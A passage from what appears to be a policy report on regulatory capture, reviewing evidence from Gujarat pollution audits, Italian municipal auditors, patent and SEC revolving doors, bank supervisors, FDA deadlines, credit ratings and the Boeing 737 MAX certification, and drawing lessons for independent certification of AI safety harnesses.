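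Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured plants under the ordinary system, without warning those auditors that they might. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just within the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

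Such a cluster could be innocent, since plants might clean up just enough to comply. It could also arise if industry had captured the standard itself and got the limit set where most plants could narrowly meet it. But in either case the re-checks would have shown the same cluster.

Across all pollutants, the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues imply roughly these results:

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
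|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| False reports of compliance | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The researchers used standard deviations to combine pollutants measured in different units. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams per litre at plants that discharged without further treatment, where the legal limit was 30.

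Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people. The within-firm evidence is weaker when the researchers compare audits with re-checks, for which they had far fewer readings.

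### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers had pollution measured at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (standard error 0.10), and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution.

This result is less certain than the one about honesty. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. The fall is also smaller and no longer statistically significant among plants that filed audits. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the dirtiest plants under the old system tended not to file. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, and the new system did not change that.

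Not many more plants obeyed the law, either. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The improvement came from the worst polluters, perhaps because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases when it was more than ten times the limit.

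### Random assignment without the rest

The experiment tested the four measures together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the measures depend on one another. If nobody checks the work, an auditor can accept higher pay and still invent the readings. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with some re-checks. And a randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory tests will probably skip them.

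There is some evidence that the bonus had its own effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. No group went without the bonus that year, though, so something else may have caused the jump.

Italy later tried random assignment without Gujarat's re-checks or accuracy bonus. Italian municipalities must have professional auditors review their accounts, and until a 2011 reform they chose the auditors themselves. From December 2012, officials drew names from a regional list as each municipality's existing auditors finished their three-year terms. Because those terms ended at different times, researchers could compare municipalities that had switched with those that had not.

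The draw broke up old relationships. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) reports that the share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share reappointed for a second term from 57% to 1%. Municipalities' net surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected over 20% more property tax. The effects were larger where the previous auditor had been a local resident, and came mostly from municipalities whose new auditor lived at least an hour away.

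Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They concluded that municipalities had been making their finances look better than they were and that the new auditors stopped this. In central and southern Italy, though not in the country as a whole, the first digits of the figures in the accounts also moved closer to the pattern that genuine figures usually follow.

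Part of this disagreement may come from the choice of comparison group, since Barone and colleagues included regions with special autonomy and Vannutelli left them out. The larger difficulty is that a higher or lower reported surplus could reflect a change in actual finances or in how honestly they were reported. Neither study had a second audit of the same books to settle which it was, as the re-checks did in Gujarat.

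Random assignment may also have a drawback. According to a later summary of Vannutelli's findings, the effects grew with auditors' expertise, which suggests a trade-off between auditors' independence and their knowledge of the client. Large municipalities also weakened the reform in December 2019, when they negotiated with the national government and won back the power to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

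### Bias in auditors who mean to be honest

An auditor in Gujarat who reported a reading without taking it presumably knew it was false. Auditors may also favor a client without realizing it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) called this moral seduction in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, and argued that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict of interest has compromised them.

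*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes three experiments that tested for this bias. In one, 139 auditors from a large US accounting firm judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company being audited had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor.

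The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly. But these auditors had reason to be on guard against bias, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". On the other hand, nobody in the experiment worked for a neutral party, so some of the gap may reflect extra caution on the investor's behalf.

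For the second experiment, Moore and colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was really worth, and earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation. The experts had valued the company at $14 million. On average, sellers' advisers valued it at $17.6 million and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

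The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts'.

The form of payment made no significant difference to these private estimates. Advisers on a flat fee showed the bias even though they gained nothing from it, as did advisers who shared in their client's gains or hoped for future work. With only 56 advisers spread over three payment schemes and two sides, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

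In a third experiment, with another 112 people, researchers paid every adviser a flat $9 and varied how well advisers knew their clients. Sellers' advisers again gave higher private estimates, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Getting to know the client for a few minutes did not significantly increase the bias. Advisers who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but that difference could also have been due to chance.

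These experiments suggest that a flat fee would not make an AI certifier impartial if its staff still thought of the developer as their client. Heavier penalties for fraud might not help much either, since people cannot easily correct a bias they underestimate. Gujarat's reform changed both how auditors were paid and whom they answered to. The firms that worked under both systems show that auditors' behaviour can change quickly. However, these auditors were mostly reporting measurements, which leave an honest auditor less room for bias than a disputed accounting case does.

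### Gujarat after the experiment

Gujarat adopted the main reforms statewide in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither the regulator nor the auditor has a say, while plants pay a fixed cost. 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, attributes the adoption partly to unusual local conditions. A court was supervising the scheme, even industry and the auditors agreed it wasn't working, and the regulator had helped run the experiment. A 2016 Harvard Kennedy School teaching case adds that the High Court had ordered the regulator in 2010 to follow up on audit reports instead of leaving them unused.

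The audit system still had problems after the order. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter in a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, examined 26 audits from 2017 to 2019. Only six estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. Some readings did not match the regulator's inspection data, and the regulator had not asked the auditors about missing emissions figures. The public could not see the audit reports. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts, although the number of permits the regulator oversaw had more than tripled since 2008. This does not prove that auditors had started lying again, but an understaffed regulator would be less likely to notice if they had.

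In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent", the business behind the project. It is unclear how this clause fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, so many boards would struggle to act on the new reports.

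### Applying the reform to safety harnesses

Some parts of a safety harness would be easier to re-check than a factory. Suppose a certifier reports that the harness around an invoice agent let through 2 unauthorized payments in 1,000 test cases. A second certifier could test a stored copy of the same software, which wouldn't change between visits as a factory's emissions do. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the second certifier might find 5 failures by chance. If it found 20, the first certifier would need to explain the difference. Both would need to use the same model, settings and permissions, which is another reason for developers to keep exact records of their configurations.

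Re-checks work less well on human oversight, because a clerk who approves most payments without reading them may read every one while a certifier is watching. Auditors in Gujarat created a similar problem by arranging their visits in advance, which let a plant run its pollution controls just for the day. Unannounced checks and records of past approvals would help with the clerk, but they wouldn't settle whether a developer's managers would heed a warning about a dangerous model. Two honest examiners could disagree about that, and a bonus for matching the re-checker would reward certifiers for guessing the re-checker's opinion. Such judgements also leave the most room for the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found.

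Random assignment needs a supply of qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and the audits took only a few days of fieldwork. A certifier might need months to understand a frontier developer's safety programme, and few organizations could do the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors need time to learn a client's business. This would preserve expertise but also give the certifier and the developer time to grow close. If only three certifiers were qualified, a developer could try to win over all three before one was assigned. This should be less of a problem for harnesses built for narrow jobs, because many more firms could learn to test them.

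The people who randomly assign certifiers and re-check their work must also be independent. If a developers' trade association controlled the list of certifiers, it could leave off the strict ones, even if assignments from that list were random. Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, which a two-year experiment would probably not reveal.

Accurate reports have little effect if the agency ignores them. Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so its threats were credible. An agency that only published certifiers' findings would have to rely on customers or courts to pressure developers.

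*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes another experiment with the Gujarat regulator, in which some plants were inspected twice as often, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections reduced pollution three times as much when the regulator chose the plants as when the same number were assigned at random, even though the regulator had poor information. An AI agency might therefore re-check certifiers at random, so that none could predict when it would face scrutiny, but send its own examiners to the developers it most suspected. If those developers had captured the agency, its officials could use the same discretion to avoid inspecting them.

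## Statistical studies of regulators' staff, fees and leniency

Researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories at random, but nobody can randomly assign careers to regulators or funding to agencies. Studies of regulators instead rely on government routines that somewhat resemble random assignment, such as a patent office distributing applications among its examiners or a law requiring two supervisors to alternate at the same bank. Several of these studies find leniency, but the evidence that industry influence caused it is much weaker.

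### The prospect of a private job

An official who hopes to work for the industry can improve the odds by being lenient with likely employers, which economists call rent seeking. But an ambitious official also has a reason to master the subject and bring hard cases, because companies and their law firms want people who know the rules and have shown that they can win. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis.

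The best evidence of rent seeking comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them, and identifies which examiners later joined which firms. Examiners a couple of years into the job typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000, while a newly qualified patent attorney can make as much as $160,000. Supervisors must approve examiners' decisions, but this is mostly a formality.

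Patent examiners granted 63% of all applications. An examiner was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more likely to grant an application if it came from a law firm that later hired that examiner. The lower estimate controls for each examiner's overall leniency and each firm's overall success rate, so neither can explain the difference. Examiners can't have picked the easy cases either, because the patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each specialist unit.

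Perhaps an examiner simply thought highly of a firm, approved its applications for that reason and later applied for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann have three pieces of evidence against this:

- Examiners were also about 5 points more generous to firms that never hired them but had offices in the same ZIP code as the firm that did. These were places where they might have worked.
- The gap in favour of future employers averaged 16 points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak years. An examiner's admiration for a firm shouldn't follow the national job market.
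- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old college, a place they had chosen before they reviewed anyone's application. Examiners who stayed at the patent office did not, which makes simple hometown loyalty an unlikely explanation.

The favoured patents were also worse, judging by citations, a common but rough measure of quality. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Examination normally adds about 65 words of limiting language to a patent's shortest independent claim, but examiners added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer words when the applicant's law firm would later hire them. The same examiners seem to have done good work when the applicant's firm was not a future employer. In those cases, the patents they granted received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues.

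*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) tracks 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. They worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007, and 31% of them had left for private law firms by the end of the data. The study measures toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether a criminal case ran alongside the civil one, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive.

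In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later left for law firms won more than their colleagues. Their cases were about as likely as their colleagues' to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. Lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. When the future employer's SEC caseload was at the 75th percentile rather than the middle of the range, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and a charge against the chief executive was 7.4% more likely.

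Talent could also explain the pattern, since the most able lawyers would win more and get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues controlled for experience and an Ivy League law degree, and modelled who was likely to leave, and the pattern remained. They rightly point out that the public gets tough enforcement either way, but if talent explains the pattern, these lawyers would have been just as tough without the prospect of a job.

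The larger gap in the evidence is the cases the SEC never brought. It does not publish the investigations it drops, and dropping one would be the most valuable favour an SEC lawyer could do. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, said in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tested for favours indirectly and found no sign of them. They reasoned that the SEC can hardly avoid filing charges in a case the press is following, so any favour would have to show up in what the lawyer charged.

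Some of their other results do suggest rent seeking. Among lawyers who left for the specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they had worked near senior officials in Washington or if they joined a firm with many SEC alumni. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive, which seems fair.

The patent and SEC results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies make different comparisons. The SEC study mainly compares lawyers with one another, averaged over the defendants they faced, while the patent study compares how one examiner treated different firms. An official can be tougher than most colleagues overall and still be lenient toward a future employer, which seems roughly true of the patent examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite similar findings that credit analysts gave companies that later hired them ratings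 about a tenth of a standard deviation higher. In one of those studies, the departing analysts were also more accurate overall.

The same could happen at an agency that certifies safety harnesses. An examiner who exposes a flaw in one developer's monitor demonstrates their skill to every other developer, but might still not report flaws at a company where they have heard of a job opening. A manager who looked only at each examiner's overall rejection rate would miss this leniency and consider the examiner strict.

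The number of former officials on a company's payroll is an even poorer guide, because a company that employs many of them may be one that faces strict rules. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* finds that companies appoint between 10.3% and 28.9% more former regulators when the rules that apply to the companies become one standard deviation more restrictive.

### Two supervisors at the same bank

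Comparisons of lenient and strict agencies are normally unreliable because companies choose where to register, and the riskier ones may seek out the softer agency. A 1994 US statute meant to cut red tape accidentally removed this problem in banking by having state and federal supervisors take turns examining state-chartered banks, on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) could therefore compare two supervisors applying the same rules to the same bank. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study's data covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets.

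Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who tended to reverse the downgrades at the next examination. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. A certifier of a developer's whole safety programme would mostly make judgements of this kind. Differences in banks' health cannot explain the gap, since a fixed schedule determined which supervisor examined a bank and when. Some banks tidied up their books shortly before a federal visit, but that would improve the federal ratings and so make the gap look smaller.

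A gap alone doesn't show which supervisor was right, but where federal supervisors had been unusually harsh relative to state supervisors, banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later. A gap one standard deviation larger went with a 40% higher likelihood. Complicated banks might both fail more and cause more disagreement between supervisors, so the researchers controlled for the size of the disagreement in either direction, and the result held. If the federal examiners were being too strict, we might also expect banks' lending to grow more slowly under federal supervision, but it did not. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause, since lenient supervisors were not assigned to states at random.

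They then looked for what made some state supervisors more lenient than others. These are their rough estimates for a change of one standard deviation in each factor:

| Change in the state or bank | Increase in state leniency relative to federal |
|---|---|
| Higher local unemployment | 50% |
| Larger bank | 30% |
| Fewer examiners moving on to jobs in finance | 25% |
| Slower growth in house prices | 20% |
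| Less spending on training | 10% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that state supervisors were lenient with banks because they worried about the local economy and lacked money and skilled staff. Measures of corruption in state government did not predict leniency. States whose examiners more often moved into finance were stricter, so the researchers found no support for the revolving door as a cause of leniency. They interpreted those moves as a sign that the examiners were good at their jobs.

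This is a weaker test of the revolving door than the one at the patent office. It uses the share of examiners who moved into finance to measure both skill and temptation. If skill made examiners stricter and temptation made them softer, the study would show only which effect was larger. A statewide average also can't show whether examiners favoured the bank that later offered them a job. Still, the study makes it unlikely that the revolving door is the main reason some states are more lenient than others.

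Fees are harder to rule out as an explanation. State supervisors are funded partly by fees that rise with a bank's assets, while the federal supervisors in the study charge nothing for an examination. A large bank can also switch to a national charter, which would deprive the state of its fees, so the extra leniency toward large banks is what we would expect if fees mattered. But large banks also employ more local people and are harder to understand, and either of these could also explain the leniency. The researchers had no data on the fees that each bank paid. In the abstract of an early draft circulated in 2012, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that regulatory capture could explain some of the differences between states. They dropped this from the 2013 abstract and reported no support for corruption as an explanation.

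Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a supervisor who is lenient with a weak bank because its closure would hurt the town is captured only if the bank worked to bring about that attitude. Depositors and taxpayers may be just as badly off either way. An AI agency told both to protect the public and to keep the domestic industry ahead could become lenient in the same way, most of all when the industry was struggling.

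### User fees and deadlines

Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the FDA has to meet deadlines. The law was a bargain among the agency, Congress, the industry and patient advocates who wanted new medicines sooner. Important new drugs got a deadline of 6 months. Other drugs got 12 months, which Congress cut to 10 in 1997. The FDA had to review nine out of ten drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

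The deadlines changed when the FDA made decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the deadlines, the approval rate among high-priority drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, the rate in the sixth month had been unusually low.

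Among 337 of the drugs, all from the deadline era, the researchers compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. (Odds that much higher would turn a 5% risk into about 15%.) Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are rare, so this estimate could easily be far off.

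The gap seems unlikely to arise just because reviewers hesitate longest over doubtful drugs and so are still considering them as the deadline approaches. The comparison group includes drugs approved after the deadline, which ought to be the most doubtful of all. Carpenter and colleagues also report similar results when they compare the rushed drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed. Their main estimates adjust for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's number of previous approvals, so the gap is not just due to which companies' drugs came up at the last minute.

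The FDA has contested this line of research from the start. An earlier version of the study appeared in 2008, and FDA staff found mistakes in its data. Carpenter corrected them but said the FDA's own records also had errors, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. In the corrected data, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Revised study still finds FDA approval rush may cause harm*. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few wrong dates could change the result substantially.

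Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar criticism of the 2012 study in *Time Enough for Safety*. After cleaning the data and adding variables they thought the original had wrongly left out, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The bunching of approvals before deadlines is well established, while the harm to safety is plausible but disputed.

Neither side's results are much evidence about the effect of fees. Every drug in the safety comparison came under the same fee law, so there is no group of drugs whose makers paid nothing. The fees also arrived together with the deadlines. The money helped pay for more reviewers (the FDA's drug centre had 1,041 employees in 1981 and 2,395 in 2005), which should have made reviews better, while the deadlines may have made them worse. Simply comparing drug safety before and after 1992 would not separate these effects.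 It is also unclear that the industry got what it wanted, because Carpenter and colleagues think that patient groups, and perhaps the drug companies themselves, lost from the hurried approvals.

Deadlines make favouritism harder to detect from review times. Even without that problem, the quicker reviews that large drug companies get fit both capture and Carpenter's account of a learning agency. Once most approvals fall just before a deadline, a company the agency trusts and one it has never heard of may both wait ten months, however differently the agency treated them. An investigator would have to compare what the reviewers asked of each company, and agencies rarely publish that.

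### A third rating agency

For most of the history of credit ratings, Moody's and S&P dominated the business of grading how likely borrowers are to default. Fitch, a smaller agency, then grew into a serious rival. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used Fitch's growth to study how competition affected Moody's and S&P's ratings.

As Fitch gained market share, ratings rose, moved less closely with the interest that investors demanded, and became worse at predicting defaults. The combination makes the study persuasive, because higher ratings alone might mean that borrowers had become safer. If they had, the ratings should have predicted defaults as well as before.

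The result fits Bolton and colleagues' model of ratings shopping, but it doesn't show that shopping was the cause. Becker and Milbourn offer several possible explanations. For instance, an agency that expects to earn less from its reputation in future has less reason to protect it now. Fitch's growth was also not random. If companies with confusing finances were the most eager for a third opinion, their ratings would have been less accurate whichever agency issued them.

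The effect of competition on government credit ratings seems to depend on which agency is gaining market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers 2000 to 2016 and finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did, even though DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. The study also finds that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

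Licensing more private certifiers of AI systems could therefore lower standards unless the government checks their work. A decline would also be harder to detect than in finance, because nobody trades on whether an AI safety system works. Bond investors price borrowers' risk every day, so researchers could compare credit ratings with those prices.

### Capture that these comparisons would miss

The effects above are measured in different units, so ranking them by size would be misleading. The patent office effect, which is the most clearly connected to a future employer, is narrower than it first appears. Suppose an examiner decides 1,000 applications before leaving, of which 20 come from the future employer and 100 from firms near that employer. At the rates the study found, the employer would get about 2 extra patents and the nearby firms about 5. If the hope of a better job also makes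 the examiner work harder on the other 880 applications, the public may benefit overall, and this would be weak capture at most.

This leniency may not count as capture on the stricter definition, because no study here observed a company doing anything to obtain it. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results don't imply any explicit deal. Even without one, an examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job has reason not to annoy it. Wei and colleagues' broader definition could still cover leniency of this kind.

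The studies could also miss the most serious kind of capture, in which an industry gets the rules themselves written in its favour. Each study compares decisions made under the same rules: one examiner's treatment of different law firms, two supervisors at one bank, or drugs approved in different months. If the rules favoured the industry in this way, every examiner would apply the same weak standard to every company, and the comparisons would show no difference. For example, a harness regulator's staff could treat every company equally while using an official test that omits the most common kind of attack.

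An AI agency might make too few decisions for researchers to detect even the narrower kind. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million patent applications to study. Suppose a harness agency approved 63% of applications, as the patent office did, and a tenth of its decisions concerned companies that would later hire the examiner. Researchers would need about 1,750 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point bias, which would take more than 40 years at 40 decisions a year.

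## Agencies that depended on the industry they approved

Some agencies make too few important decisions for researchers to learn much from statistics. But when one of those decisions ends in disaster or scandal, an official inquiry can demand emails, test records and testimony that researchers would not otherwise see. Inquiries have examined four such agencies: the board that kept newcomers off America's main air routes, the regulator that certified the Boeing 737 MAX, Japan's nuclear regulator before the Fukushima accident, and the US agency that collected money from offshore drilling while enforcing its safety rules.

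### The board that protected the trunk airlines

From 1938 the US Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. A new airline had to show that "public convenience and necessity" required its service. Airlines already in business got certificates under a grandfather clause, and the larger ones became known as the trunk airlines.

The Civil Aeronautics Board admitted no new trunk airline in 40 years, as critics often say. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy found that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to enter scheduled domestic service and granted none. In 1967 World Airways applied to fly from coast to coast at low fares. The board held the application for more than six years, then dismissed it because the evidence was out of date.

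The board did let in some new airlines, though people sometimes repeat the claim as if it had let in none. After the Second World War it certified local-service airlines, which linked smaller towns to the main network. Supplemental airlines also operated, mostly flying charters. The House Subcommittee on Transportation and Aeronautics' *Limited Air Carrier Certificates* (1961) records hearings on three bills that would have let the board give supplemental airlines limited certificates. The trunk airlines still kept most of the profitable routes.

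The board depended on the airlines because Congress had made it responsible for their financial health. The 1938 law, which the airlines had wanted, required the board to promote air transport as well as regulate it. If a new competitor had driven an established airline into bankruptcy, it would have looked like the board's failure. The board also considered the airlines' costs when it set fares, and it relied on the airlines for that information.

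Passengers paid for this protection through higher fares. In the mid-1970s, a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost about $19, and the board had no power over it because it stayed within one state. The slightly longer flight from Boston to Washington, which the board regulated, cost about $42. The trunk airlines attributed the difference to California's better weather and busier routes, which might explain some of it but hardly all.

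The board's end is hard to explain by capture alone. According to *Airline Deregulation*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets, Kennedy held hearings in 1975 after the board proposed guidelines that would have ended cheap transatlantic charters. The board then set up a review committee, which recommended deregulation. Congress agreed in 1978, over the objections of most trunk airlines, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

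This is one of the clearest cases of strong capture we have, because the public did better without the board's control of fares and entry. But abolishing the board was fairly safe because a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulated safety. If one AI agency both tested safety harnesses and decided who could enter the market, Congress could not abolish the agency without losing the tests.

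### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before US airlines can fly it. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The fullest account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records.

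The FAA has delegated work to people in the industry for more than 50 years, and the practical case for it is strong. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on a travel blog, compares roughly 400 certification engineers at the FAA with at least 40,000 engineers at Boeing. Delegation was supposed to let the FAA leave routine items to the company and concentrate on whatever was new or dangerous. In outline, it worked like this:

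1. Boeing wrote certification plans that explained how it would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules.
2. The FAA chose which tasks to keep and which to delegate.
3. For a delegated task, a Boeing employee known as an authorized representative examined the tests and analysis and decided, on the FAA's behalf, whether the design complied.
4. The FAA reviewed a selection of this work according to risk, and issued the certificate.

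A change in 2005 made the representatives more dependent on Boeing. Before then, the FAA had appointed them individually, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed its own 1,500 or so representatives, and its managers handled most communication with the FAA. This saved the agency's specialists from answering many questions, but a worried representative would normally take the problem to the company. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to expect to lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

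The FAA also delegated more certification tasks to Boeing as the project went on, from 28 of 87 (about a third) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA had at first kept safety documents about the nose-down software, but later delegated them to Boeing.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, and there were more than 60 representatives for each engineer. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, and some of these staff were new to the work.

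### What the FAA did not know about the software

Boeing added the software, called MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines affected its stability in some conditions. MCAS could move the tail surfaces without a command from the pilot, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The House investigators found several points at which Boeing knew something important and the relevant FAA staff did not:

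| Year | What Boeing knew or did | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took over 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | No sign that any of the four representatives who knew of it told the FAA |
| 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | No sign that the representative who agreed to the plan passed this on |
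| 2015 | A representative asked whether one failed sensor could set off MCAS wrongly | Colleagues largely dismissed the question, and it went no further |
| March 2016 | Managers made MCAS more powerful at low speeds | FAA test pilots knew, but the offices overseeing Boeing and pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | A representative doubted whether pilots could handle repeated activations | Boeing made small adjustments and did not share the concern |
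| 2017 | Boeing learned that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft | A representative knew and did not report it |

The simulator result mattered because federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The 2016 redesign, which made MCAS more powerful, mattered even more. Hours after managers approved it, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed thought the request concerned the earlier, weaker version. Investigators could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

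The FAA was therefore partly uninformed and partly disorganized. Its own test pilots knew about the redesign, and no company stopped them from telling their colleagues.

Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyer told the committee that the 2013 meeting ended with a decision to keep using the name MCAS. But according to the meeting record, Boeing would use the name internally and describe the software to outsiders as an addition to the older system, so the investigators' account is better supported.

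No rule required Boeing to report the simulator test, and the investigators accept that some of the other omissions broke no rules either. A later federal audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That is worrying because the process let a company decide that its regulator didn't need to know about a catastrophic test result. An AI developer could likewise withhold a failed test of its monitor unless the rules required it to report unfavourable results.

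The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires evidence that the industry deliberately shifted policy. The 2013 plan is good evidence that Boeing employees tried to reduce scrutiny, but it concerns one system. The evidence about FAA managers is more direct. Agency specialists objected to the design of the MAX's rudder cables and to the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, and their managers sided with Boeing both times. In both cases, the managers' own staff had given them the information they needed.

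A report by the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, under its Republican chairman Roger Wicker, also found undue influence. It concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA tests of pilots' reaction times after both crashes, when the agency was under intense public scrutiny and deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### Pressure on the staff

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Two senior managers on the MAX later told investigators that they had known about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

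The FAA commissioned a survey of its safety staff, which ran from October 2019 to February 2020. Among those who answered, 43% thought the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56% said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But 71% thought their immediate manager supported safety, so the distrust was mostly directed at people higher up.

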